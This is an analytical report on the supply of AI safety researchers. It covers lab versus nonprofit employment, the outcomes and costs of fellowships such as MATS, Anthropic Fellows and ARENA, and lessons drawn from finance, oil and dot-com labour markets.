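AI systems are much worse at judging research that has no score. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, scored below chance.

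The human figure is also unimpressive. Experts disagree with each other on almost a quarter of the pairs, so some proposals may be about equally good. Still, by this measure, general progress in AI does not seem to have brought better research taste.

Together these results support employers' belief that taste will keep its value longest. They also suggest that experience alone does not protect a job. An experienced researcher who mostly works on improving scores on known failures may be easier to replace than a junior researcher who is unusually good at spotting failures nobody has measured.

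The worry for the supply of researchers is that juniors will have fewer chances to develop research taste. People have usually developed it by running other people's experiments and seeing which ideas worked. If AI runs the experiments, organisations have less reason to hire juniors, and the field could be short of senior researchers ten years later. On the other hand, a senior researcher who directs AI agents needs fewer human assistants, which would make the shortage of supervisors less serious. Applied ML teams will presumably need fewer juniors too. Young researchers would then have worse alternatives to safety work and be keener on safety jobs, but this wouldn't create more of those jobs.

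These forecasts deserve some caution. MATS Research published a similar assessment in 2024, and a reader who asked how well it had held up was told that nobody had checked formally, but that its predictions seemed to have been right in direction.

### Inside or outside the labs

Safety researchers with a choice of employers disagree about where to work. This disagreement became public in the autumn of 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models there and at OpenAI, and said neither company was acting responsibly.

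Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further a month later. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argued that safety efforts inside the companies weren't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also accused the companies of giving safety research a lower priority.

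Bengio has a stake in the matter because he is recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Like Barnes, he has money but needs people. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero that month, and he wrote that it and similar groups lacked time and people. If LawZero spent nothing on computers, $200 million would pay about 500 researchers for a year at the middle of METR's salary range. That is nearly as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field.

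In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) warn that as labs draw professors and students away from universities, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They work at Stanford and the University of Texas, and have watched friends and colleagues leave. Their concern is broader than technical safety research, but it applies there too, because a government that wants independent advice on a lab's alignment claims needs experts whom the lab doesn't employ.

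In his essay, Bengio grants that people inside the labs have vastly more information and resources. Chandar and Frazier also acknowledge in theirs that lab staff use models months ahead of anything the public has. They add that the median OpenAI researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. An alignment researcher who leaves a lab may lose both this help and access to the models they want to study.

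The other argument for staying is that somebody worse would take over. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon described a belief at Anthropic that no rival would act as responsibly. People who hold that belief may still worry about the risks. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic as its alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that employees tended to be more worried the more senior they were.

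Whether a researcher's departure from a lab helps depends on who would replace them. If experienced safety researchers are as scarce as employers say, the lab can't easily find another, and its models may be less safe for a while. So the argument that somebody else would do the job anyway is weaker for an alignment lead than for an engineer on a product team. But scarcity makes the researcher just as valuable to METR or LawZero, so it doesn't favour either staying or leaving.

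The two sides disagree about whether more research inside a lab would change what the lab does. If the main obstacle is technical, the best place to work is probably inside a lab, where the models are. But if competition would push a company to release a risky model whatever its safety team found, another good result from that team won't help much, and someone outside the company who can tell the public may do more.

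In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026), who was about to join METR, argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that there won't be the political will to slow down while outsiders can't see what is happening. He writes that his former colleagues want to do the right thing but feel trapped, since less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

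His move shows that people do leave labs for nonprofits, even without the offer of shares, but one case can't show how common this is. Such moves could become more common after the labs go public, because staff who have made their fortunes can afford to ignore the pay gap. The Next Web reports that some researchers want to secure their equity before then, which would keep them at the labs in the meantime.

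Benton's move also leaves the number of safety researchers unchanged, as would most moves from a lab's alignment team to LawZero. The field grows only if people who weren't doing safety research take it up. Bengio addressed his letter to all the researchers he had trained or influenced, many of whom build models for a living. If a few of them took up safety research in response, they would bring experience that employers say they can't find.

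## Safety fellowships: where their alumni go and what they cost

Fellowships train newcomers for safety research and let employers observe them at work. Many fellows could also take applied ML jobs, so alumni records are some of the most direct evidence on whether industry draws away potential safety researchers.

### From application to job search

The largest technical fellowship is MATS, which MATS Research runs in Berkeley and London. Fellows go through six stages.

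1. **Selection.** According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest. For experimental research, half the score was for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. About 600 people advanced and applied to particular mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list.
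2. **Mentor.** Each fellow works with a researcher from a lab, a nonprofit or a government institute. Some mentors give close technical direction, while others discuss only the broad approach. A research manager also checks on progress and helps with stalled projects.
3. **Stipend and computing power.** Fellows who start in January 2027 will get $6,400 a month from MATS, plus housing, meals and travel. Those on technical projects can spend up to another $16,000 a month on computing.
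4. **Project.** Over 12 weeks, fellows write a research plan, run the project and present a poster.
5. **Extension.** Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month. They need their mentor's endorsement and a good anonymous review of their work. About 75% of fellows continue, MATS (2026) told applicants that January.
6. **Job search.** Research managers give career advice and help with applications. A mentor's recommendation may matter more, since safety employers rely heavily on people they trust.

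The stipend is equivalent to $76,800 a year, about twice the American PhD fellowship of $37,000 but less than half the $177,000 in a typical AI job posting. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 30% of alumni said they would have come without any stipend.

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays much more. It began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has taken more than 200 since early 2025. Anthropic researchers pitch projects, and the fellows choose one and shape it with them over four months. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the stipend comes to a little over $65,000 for the four months, or about $200,000 at an annual rate. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic accepts around 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants.

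ARENA is a four- to five-week course in London that teaches interpretability, reinforcement learning and how to test language models. It pays for participants' travel and accommodation. ARENA received 571 applications for the course that ended in June 2026, and 26 people finished. They estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them almost ten weeks.

Applied ML employers would value most of what ARENA teaches, so ARENA selects applicants partly on how likely they are to choose safety over general AI development. It also recruits from industry, and seven of the 29 people on its January 2026 course had worked as software engineers for at least a year. If they move into safety research, the field gains engineers whom other employers have already trained.

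### What alumni do next

The 2024 MATS survey covered alumni who took part in the program between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who answered, 49% were working or interning in alignment or AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable.

MATS originally put the share working on capabilities at 7%. It then removed two people who hadn't finished the programme in the period and two who had responded too late. Including the late respondents would make the share 4.1%, or three people. The share is small either way, but the category is imprecise because some people on labs' safety teams selected both safety and capabilities.

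Independent research is also an ambiguous outcome, because it may mean that someone has a grant and a promising project or that they are between job applications. One alumnus in the survey found short-term grants too stressful and had been applying for suitable safety jobs "for years".

Results from the spring 2024 MATS extension suggest that jobs were hard to find. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied and followed up with 18 of them about five months after the extension ended. Eleven (61%) were working full time on safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. Of the 18, six were independent researchers and four were doing PhDs.

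Almost all of the 16 fellows who answered an earlier survey, at the end of the extension, had hoped to join an existing safety organisation. Many worried about labs asking for three to five years of engineering experience. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and then joined a safety team at one. One person joined a lab, but in a technical job outside safety. So at least some fellows wanted safety jobs and couldn't get them. This differs from industry outbidding safety employers, but the effect on the field is similar if those fellows eventually give up and take ML jobs.

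By August 2026, MATS had 631 alumni, and it reported that 75% of those who had graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. In January, it had reported about 80% for all alumni. If the two figures are comparable, the drop is around 25 people out of 500. MATS also trains people in policy and other fields, so 75% is not the share doing technical safety research.

MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, but its published analysis is hard to use. One column implies that about 81% of the alumni analysed worked at frontier labs, while the accompanying text gives a figure of 50–80% or more for safety nonprofits or companies. Both figures can be true only if many people were in both groups.

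Other programmes seem to keep a similar share of people in the field. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and estimated that around 80% were still in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. About 4.5% were at frontier labs in jobs outside the safety teams. Clay made both estimates quickly, without formally defining a safety job. Several of the programmes train people for policy or journalism, and some of the people were still on a fellowship.

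Clay's count of repeat fellowships is firmer. Seventy-two people, or 11.1%, took another fellowship afterwards. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, a ten-week research fellowship in Cambridge. A second fellowship can be useful, since three months is a short time to change careers. But someone who goes from one fellowship to the next is counted as having stayed in safety, even if they never get a job in the field.

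Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company full time to work on safety. ARENA's results are much harder to credit to the course. Six of its 26 participants in mid-2026 had full-time safety jobs lined up when they finished, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of taking the course.

### How the figures could mislead

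The simplest problem with the first MATS survey is its 46% response rate, which left out about 85 people. The table shows how much their answers could change the results.

| Survey | Answered | Reported in safety | If no non-respondents were | If all non-respondents were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni to summer 2023 | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Spring 2024 extension, full time | 18 of 36 | 61% | 31% | 81% |

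The true figure is probably between the two extremes, but people who have left the field probably have less reason to answer. MATS says this about its own 2025 survey and treats the result as an upper bound. Looking people up online avoids some of this problem, but Clay's data still miss anyone who doesn't list the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who moved to an advertising company might well leave it out.

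Selection is a bigger problem. MATS looks for strong motivation to pursue a safety career, and 15% of the MATS alumni in Clay's data had already done another fellowship. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants came from safety work or fellowships. Many of these people would probably have entered the field anyway, so a high share of alumni in safety jobs may mostly show that a programme is good at picking committed people.

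The surveys tried to address this by asking alumni what difference the programme had made. In 2024, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. An answer of "possibly" is weak evidence that the programme made the difference. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Only 8% of those who had got past the first round of interviews for a job said that MATS hadn't helped.

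Alumni would find it very hard to know what they would have done without a programme, and those who now have good safety jobs may be inclined to thank whoever helped. Still, some of their answers are quite specific. One said that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and wasn't sure whether the change was for the better. Another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their ML job.

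### A fairer test

The ideal test would be to choose fellows at random from the qualified applicants. An easier one is to compare applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off, who should otherwise be almost identical.

MATS has a cut-off at roughly the 600th-highest score, but its mentors almost never choose people from the lowest-scoring deciles above it. People just above the cut-off are therefore hardly more likely to become fellows than people just below it, so comparing the two groups would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship's effects.

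The waiting list offers a more promising comparison. Some people on it get a place because someone else declines, while others with a similar ranking don't. MATS could follow both groups for several years and compare how many are doing safety research. The two groups should be of similar ability because selection is imprecise. In three recent cohorts, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows.

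One cohort would be far too small. If half of 63 people got in, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points either way. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so three years of lists that size would reduce the margin to about eight points, which is small enough to detect a large effect.

The comparison would have other difficulties:

- Rejected people try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, or 26%, had applied before. Others go to a different fellowship. If that trains them equally well, the comparison would show no effect from MATS even though fellowships work.
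- People without a place have little reason to answer a survey. Researchers would have to look up everyone's job and papers in the same way. MATS already keeps a record of fellows' publications, with 584 entries from five cohorts, according to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, and could extend it to people on the waiting list.
- A fellow may get a job that someone from the waiting list would otherwise have had. The fellowship then changes who works in safety without changing how many people do.

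Research on universities is a good reason to account for selection when judging fellowships. *Elite Schools and Opting-In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) compares people who applied to similar colleges. Male graduates of more selective colleges earn more, but the difference disappeared once the study controlled for selection in this way. MATS may help its fellows much more than a selective college helps its students, but the fellows' later success isn't enough to show that.

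### Cost per added researcher

In late 2024, MATS's Ryan Kidd said that it could take more people at $35,000 each. To turn Kidd's figure into a cost per added researcher, let C be the cost per fellow, s the share of fellows who later work in safety, and f the share of those who would have done so anyway:

cost per added researcher = C ÷ (s × (1 − f))

Suppose 75% of fellows enter the field, which is the latest MATS figure. If 60% of those people would have entered anyway, the fellowship adds 30 researchers for every 100 fellows, at a cost of about $117,000 per added researcher.

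That cost excludes the programme's extension. Longterm Wiki lists an October 2024 grant of $709,567 to extend the programme for up to ten mentors and scholars, or at least $71,000 each. If three quarters of fellows continue at that cost, the average cost per fellow rises to about $88,000.

| Would have entered anyway | 12-week programme only | With extension |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $67,000 | $168,000 |
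| 60% | $117,000 | $293,000 |
| 90% | $467,000 | $1.17 million |

The estimated cost of adding one researcher varies sevenfold depending on the share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway, which nobody has measured. If that share is 60%, the cost with the extension is about nine months of pay at the middle of METR's salary range, which is good value if the person stays for ten years. If it is 90%, the cost would cover an experienced METR researcher's pay for three years.

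These are 2024 prices, and costs have risen since. The stipend and maximum computing budget for a technical fellow in early 2027 total about $62,000 for 12 weeks, excluding housing, staff and any extension. The calculation also leaves out the cost of mentors' time, which is scarcer than money. A mentor on a METR salary who spends a tenth of their time on one fellow contributes about $9,000 worth of time over 12 weeks.

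On the other hand, the formula doesn't count the benefit of making people better researchers or getting them into the field sooner. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months. The research fellows do during the programme also has some value.

The formula implies that a fellowship trying to maximise the share of its alumni in safety jobs could easily choose the wrong applicants. Suppose one type of applicant has a 90% chance of working in safety after a fellowship, but nine in ten of those who do would have done so anyway. A hundred of these fellows add nine researchers. Another type, perhaps physicists who know nobody in the field, has only a 40% chance, but just 30% of those who make it would have done so without the fellowship, so a hundred of them add 28.

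Comparing programmes is harder still. ARENA's grant for 2025 was £817,200, about $1 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025* (2025). If it paid for three courses of 28 people, each place cost about $12,000. But some people do ARENA and then MATS, so both programmes can count the same researcher. Holton, discussing MATS and a cheaper programme that often comes before it, points out that programmes at different stages complement each other, so their costs per researcher can't be cleanly compared.

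### Who pays for safety research outside the labs

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, supports much of this training. It recommended $3.4 million for two MATS cohorts, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). It also funded research expenses for the second cohort, and ARENA thanks it for supporting the 2026 course. A change in the foundation's priorities could therefore affect several ways into the field at once.

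Donors also fund research groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the donors that made commitments in 2025 to FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. FAR.AI plans to use the money to expand its research and field-building.

Governments have also become important funders of alignment research. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the project's total funding at £27 million. Partners include government bodies in Canada and Australia, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, so the labs fund some of the research done outside them.

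More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the first 60 grants. Many more people were willing to do alignment research than the project could pay, though some of the proposals were weak or irrelevant. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford. Established academics can use grants like these to enter the field without changing jobs.

If the 60 projects used all £27 million, they would get an average of £450,000 each. At Oxford, that would pay one postdoc's salary for about ten years, or three postdocs' salaries for a little over three years, before overheads and computing.

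Most of these grants fund temporary work. Money for MATS pays for stipends, computing, housing and programme staff. The Alignment Project's grants pay for people, time and computing on particular projects. A grant to an organisation such as FAR.AI can support longer-term jobs, but those jobs still depend on donors renewing the grant. A product team pays its engineers from revenue or investment and can more credibly promise a long career. A researcher with a family might reasonably prefer the product job even at the same salary.

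The new MATS Residency fills part of the gap between a fellowship and a permanent post by supporting researchers with their own research agendas for 6 to 24 months. According to Larkin, it pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 people annually. If all 30 places were filled at the midpoint of that range, salaries would cost $6.6 million a year.

Wealth from lab shares could pay for far more than this, but there is little public evidence that much of it has reached safety research. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project came from the company, not from employees selling shares and donating the proceeds. Some researchers are reportedly waiting to secure their equity before the labs go public, so large donations may come later. But METR refuses donations from lab employees, and other groups that judge the labs' safety may have to decide whether to accept money from people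 whose wealth depends on those companies.

### Recruiting for labs or supplying independent groups

The Anthropic programme recruits for Anthropic. If the 35% applies to all 200 fellows, the company has hired about 70 of them, more than the 40 safety staff McAleese counted there in 2025. The stipend and computing budget come to about $125,000 per fellow, or roughly $360,000 per hire, which is about one year's pay at the bottom of Anthropic's range for alignment researchers. For this price, the company can observe each candidate for four months and also gets research from those it doesn't hire. Few nonprofits could afford to recruit this way. Anthropic says it has also helped many fellows get safety jobs elsewhere.

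MATS has done more for independent groups. About 10% of its alumni have co-founded a safety organisation or research team, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the founders got to know each other and saw each other's work there. Each new organisation also creates jobs for other people, which the cost per added researcher doesn't include. Because the field has more qualified juniors than posts, one founder may be worth several extra fellows.

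MATS alumni work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at METR, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, but MATS publishes no usable breakdown by employer. Many of its mentors work at labs, so a fellow's most useful reference may well come from a lab employee.

Alumni also move on from their first positions. Johannes Treutlein went from MATS in 2022 to a PhD at Berkeley, and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. A survey in 2023 would have counted him at a university and missed his later move to a lab. Another alumnus told MATS in 2024 that they were about to pause their PhD to join an alignment team at Anthropic. Universities and nonprofits may therefore train people whom labs hire a few years later, even if few fellows go straight to labs.

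The Residency gives some of these people an alternative. Its top salary is about the same as METR's minimum and $65,000 below Anthropic's minimum for alignment researchers, so it will probably appeal most to people who care a lot about choosing their own research.

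## Other fields: what happened when finance, oil and technology firms paid more

All the fellowship records date from an AI boom, so they can't show what happens when another employer pays more for decades or suddenly stops hiring. Finance, oil and the dot-com boom provide examples of both. How well they apply to safety research depends on whether people who leave can use their skills if they return, whether the better-paying employer also does some of the work the field values, and how long training takes.

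### How much more finance paid

Until 1990, American finance workers earned about the same as workers with similar education in other industries. By 2006 they earned 50% more on average, and top executives in finance earned 250% more, according to Philippon and Reshef's *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (2012). Among people with postgraduate degrees, the pay gap between financiers and engineers grew from under 5% in 1980 to over 30% in the early 2000s.

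Some of that extra pay compensated people for risk. Philippon and Reshef found that changes in earnings risk could explain about half of the increase in the average premium. An earlier version, *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2009), estimated that 30–50% of the recent gap was rent, meaning pay beyond what employers needed to attract the workers. When jobs pay rents, more people want them than can get them. A scientist who looked up a banker's salary would therefore have overestimated both the benefit of moving to finance and how easily they could get a job there.

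### Whether the best scientists left

Under Roy's model, the strongest scientists should leave first if the better-paid work needs similar abilities and its pay rises more steeply with talent. The second condition seems to hold in finance. In *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium*, Célérier and Vallée (2015) used a feature of the French education system to measure the talent of graduates from elite institutions, and compared it with their pay. The same increase in talent raised pay three times as much in finance as in the rest of the economy. In the published version, Célérier and Vallee (2019) add that the return to talent had risen faster in finance since the 1980s. The share of graduates from top French engineering schools who worked in finance rose from 2% in 1986 to 8% in 2011.

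Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, used Swedish records of workers' cognitive and non-cognitive ability. By contrast, they found no evidence that talent in finance had improved, on average or at the top, while pay in the industry soared. They concluded that finance workers were capturing growing rents and that worries about a brain drain were exaggerated.

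The two studies reach different conclusions about why finance pays so much. The French draft attributes almost the whole premium to talent, while the Swedish study concludes that talent can't account for the premium's growth. Both could still be right about who leaves for finance, because banks may pay brilliant physicists very well without attracting many of them.

The most detailed evidence on individuals covers MIT graduates. Shu (2016), in *Innovating in Science and Engineering or “Cashing In” on Wall Street?*, matched their grades to their later patents and, for the classes of 2006 to 2008, to their first jobs. About 9% of science and engineering majors went straight into finance, more than into any other industry. Among mathematics majors, 24.5% went into finance.

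Students whose grades were one standard deviation higher than those of otherwise similar students received 40% more patents and were 44% less likely to start in finance. Grades in the final year, when students take their most advanced courses, predicted patents best. Among mathematics and engineering majors, those who chose finance were about 50% more likely to have joined a fraternity or sorority or played varsity sport. They also reported learning less about any one field in depth.

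Shu offers two explanations. Banks may value general analytical and social skills more than specialised knowledge, or they may want the best scientists but find that those people prefer science. If the second is right, finance could have raised pay much further without attracting many of these scientists.

The MIT result is less reassuring than it looks because the students with the best grades mostly went to graduate school. Those who joined science and engineering companies had weaker grades, which did not differ significantly from those of students who joined banks. The study therefore shows that top students preferred further study to a job at 22. When Shu checked online profiles in 2014, under 5% of people who had started in science or engineering had switched to finance. But many who began a PhD in 2008 would only just have finished it, so the data end at about the age when AI researchers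 most often leave universities.

The same paper also traced 462 of about 860 top scorers in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Those who finished in the top five were less likely than other top scorers to have ever worked in finance, even as interns. The paper relied on LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and other online sources, where academics are probably easier to find than hedge fund employees.

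### What else finance took

The finance boom of the 2000s drew in engineers and made them less likely to become entrepreneurs later, according to a 2018 study by Gupta and Hacamo described in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019). This is compatible with the evidence from MIT, because the social and general analytical skills that banks seem to look for are also useful to founders. Finance could therefore take few of the best inventors and still reduce the number of new technology companies.

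Something similar could happen in safety research. A generalist who would have founded or managed a nonprofit may have more to offer a product team than an interpretability specialist does. If the generalist joined a product team, the field would lose the jobs they would have created, even if all its best researchers stayed.

AI companies also have more reason than banks to recruit the best researchers, because they are hiring for AI research, and Miserocchi and colleagues' evidence suggests that the largest firms succeed. The MIT evidence is therefore probably too optimistic a guide to AI on this point.

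In another respect, the comparison with finance is too pessimistic. Banks did no physics, so a physicist who joined one left the field, whereas an alignment researcher who joins Anthropic may still work on alignment. Skills also transfer back more easily in AI. Of the MIT graduates who started in finance, 61% were still there six to eight years later, and by then a trader's knowledge of fluid dynamics would have been out of date. An engineer who has spent those years training language models for a product has practised much of what an experimental safety team needs.

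Training takes about as long for finance as for alignment research, since both draw on people with quantitative degrees, often PhDs. *Finance and the Misallocation of Scientific, Engineering and Mathematical Talent* found that between 1980 and 2014 the share of science, engineering and mathematics talent grew faster in American finance than in high technology, and that the trend did not reverse after the recession of 2008–09.

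### Oil prices and petroleum engineers

Enrolment in petroleum engineering follows the oil price closely enough to show how long students take to respond. For much of 2014 oil cost more than $100 a barrel, and a bachelor's degree could lead to a six-figure starting salary. The price then fell as low as $26, before recovering to between $40 and $60. JPT's *Dramatic Enrollment Shifts Plague Petroleum Engineering Programs* (2018), an article in a petroleum industry magazine, gives these figures for American undergraduates:

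| Autumn | Petroleum engineering students | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11,474 | – |
| 2015 | 11,069 | −4% |
| 2016 | 8,712 | −21% |
| 2017 | 6,263 | −28% |

Enrolment took two years to start falling sharply, but individual students may have reacted sooner. The totals include people already partway through a degree, so they would have fallen gradually even if new students had immediately stopped choosing the subject.

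The number of graduates fell later still, more than three years after the crash. Universities were expected to award more than 2,000 bachelor's degrees in each of the three academic years to 2017–18, then about 1,220 and 680 in the next two. Lloyd Heinze, a professor at Texas Tech University who compiled the figures, said his department needed four or five years to significantly change how many students it graduated.

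The boom also made it harder to teach the students it attracted. At Penn State, enrolment rose from 184 in 2010 to 860 in 2014. At one point the department had about 100 students for every member of staff, when its head thought 20 was right. The same high salaries were also drawing away teachers and potential teachers, according to Inside Energy's *Falling Oil Prices Leave Petroleum Engineering Students Out In The Cold*. AI departments face the same problem when companies recruit professors just as more students apply.

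The University of Texas avoided overcrowding by limiting admissions when it had about 17 applicants for each place. This protected the teaching, but it also meant high pay in the oil industry could do little to increase the number of engineers trained there. Limits on PhD places similarly restrict how many people can enter AI.

Some of the professors JPT interviewed in early 2018 expected graduates to be scarce within two or three years. By May 2020, oil prices were weak again. Even people who know an industry well can misjudge how demand will change in the time it takes to earn a degree. Ryoo and Rosen warned of this when they argued against training engineers ahead of demand.

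### Evidence from an earlier oil boom

Enrolment can change for reasons unrelated to oil, so a comparison group helps. In *Industry Fluctuations and College Major Choices*, Han and Winters (2019) studied the boom of the 1970s and the bust of the 1980s using a large census survey that asks graduates what they studied. They used difference-in-differences to compare people born in energy-producing states with people born elsewhere, according to the year they turned 18.

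Petroleum engineering and geology became more popular in the boom and less popular in the bust, and the swings were larger among people born in energy states. Han and Winters think their estimates are too small, because birth state is only a rough guide to where someone grew up, and the year a person turned 18 to when they chose a subject. They also found that geology responded faster than petroleum engineering, perhaps because geology courses were easier to find. In 1980 only 15 states had a university offering a bachelor's degree in petroleum engineering.

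High pay can also lead people to get less training. Han and Winters cite several studies in which local energy booms led young people to leave education earlier, since they could get well-paid jobs without a degree. Some research suggests that many of them went back to school after the boom. A PhD student who leaves for a product team could also go back, but would have to live on a student stipend again after several years on an engineer's salary.

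Geology is a closer parallel to AI than petroleum engineering is, because petroleum engineers have few employers outside oil and gas, while geologists also work on water supplies, natural hazards and environmental problems. If oil salaries attract students to geology and some of them end up protecting groundwater, the oil industry has increased the supply of workers for a different and perhaps more socially valuable job.

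The American Geosciences Institute's short analysis *Oil Decoupled as the Major Geoscience Enrollment and Employment Driver in 2005* (2020) compared oil prices, employment of geoscientists and enrolment. After 2005 the link between the oil price and employment weakened a lot, because geoscientists worked in so many other areas. But the shale boom still raised enrolment in the mid-2010s. The analysis relies on correlations over five-year periods, which contain very few data points, and it doesn't show where the extra students went to work.

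Choi, Lou and Mukherjee (2026) found that when an industry produces superstar firms, the number of students choosing related subjects rises sharply, even after accounting for the industry's earlier wages and share returns. Those students then earn less when they enter the job market, and the damage to their careers can last for decades. News stories about AI researchers with nine-figure pay packages could plausibly have the same effect on enrolment, although few of the students will receive such an offer.

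### The dot-com generation

Students had to choose a degree before they could join the oil boom, but during the dot-com boom many graduates could respond more quickly by taking a different first job. Hombert and Matray followed skilled workers in France from 1994 to 2015. The share who began their careers in information and communication technology (ICT) rose from 17% to 31% during the boom, then dropped back to 19%. People who already had jobs elsewhere contributed almost nothing to the net movement in either direction.

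The newcomers started on 5% more than similar people in other sectors, but the advantage disappeared when the boom ended, and by 2015 they earned 6% less. Over 15 years, they earned about 4% (€18,000) less in total. To find out why, Hombert and Matray compared three generations of ICT workers.

| Started work | Starting pay in ICT, relative to other sectors | Relative pay by 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–96, before the boom | Similar or slightly higher | 6% lower |
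| 1998–2001, during the boom | 5% higher | 6% lower |
| 2003–05, after the bust | Slightly lower | About the same |

If the boom had attracted weaker workers, those who joined before it should have done better than those who joined during it. If ICT companies had needed fewer people after the bust, the last group to join should have suffered as well. Neither happened, which leaves the explanation that what people learned during the boom soon became obsolete.

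Two other results support this explanation. Among people who started in ICT during the boom, pay grew unusually slowly only for those in technical jobs, not for managers. Job losses in the crash also explain very little, since almost all of the relative decline in pay happened while people stayed in the same job. A later version of the paper, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), found that investors had put disproportionate amounts of money into the firms whose workers' productivity later fell most.

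Dot-com workers are a fairly good guide to how well AI engineers' skills will transfer, because both groups work with fast-changing technology. A researcher who plans to work on products for ten years and then move into safety may find that much of what they learned has lost its value. The French results are a reason to move before those skills become outdated. They don't show that a researcher who spent the whole decade in safety would have more valuable skills, since technical skills could become obsolete just as quickly there.

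The dot-com boom is a less useful guide to whether industry draws people away from a field. ICT companies were developing the new technology themselves, and the study doesn't identify a separate group of people doing socially valuable work with the same skills. The French records also cover only private employers, so anyone who left a start-up for a public research institute drops out of the data.

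The financial lesson is also limited. *Careers in Finance* (2026) points out that people are unlikely to choose an industry based only on the pay gap at one moment. A student who knew about the later losses might have hesitated over a 5% premium. But after three years, AI academics who moved to industry had gained 63% more than those who changed university, and losses like those in France would remove only a small part of that.

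### If AI companies hire less

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in autumn 2026. This may not reduce hiring, but it is a reason to ask how a cut in hiring would affect safety recruitment.

At first a downturn should make more people willing to do safety research, because everyone who trained during the boom would still be qualified, while product jobs would pay less or be harder to get. In the invented example, the boom doubled the pool to 20,000 people, who would give up $100,000 on average to do safety research. If the pay gap then narrows from $300,000 to its old level of $200,000, the number choosing safety rises from 996 to 2,707, twice as many as before the boom. Even if the newcomers would give up only $50,000 on average, the number rises from 523 to 1,536. The benefit of crowding in could therefore be largest just after a boom ends.

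People willing to do safety research also need jobs, and many of those jobs depend on the AI industry, whereas university physics departments didn't depend on bank profits. Frontier labs employ many safety researchers and pay for some of the research done elsewhere. A lab that was short of money might well cut the safety work furthest from its products, and donors whose wealth is in AI shares would have less to give at the same time. Government institutes and nonprofits that don't rely on the labs' money, such as METR, would be in a much better position to hire.

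If AI companies cut jobs, the candidates available to safety teams would depend on which jobs were cut. After the 2008 financial crisis, the share of MIT science and engineering majors who went into finance fell by 40% in a year. But *Are the “Best and Brightest” Going into Finance?* (Shu, 2014) found that most of the lost jobs were in less quantitative work such as investment banking, and that the losses mainly affected management and economics students. If AI companies mostly cut sales staff, safety teams would gain few useful candidates.

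New graduates would probably respond first, since they have to choose a job anyway. The French data suggest that experienced people rarely change sector even when pay shifts a lot, which is discouraging for safety organisations that mainly want experienced researchers. Experienced engineers may be more willing to move from a product team to a safety team, though, because that is a smaller change than switching industries. Those who have just lost a job may also be easier to recruit, because they need a new one.

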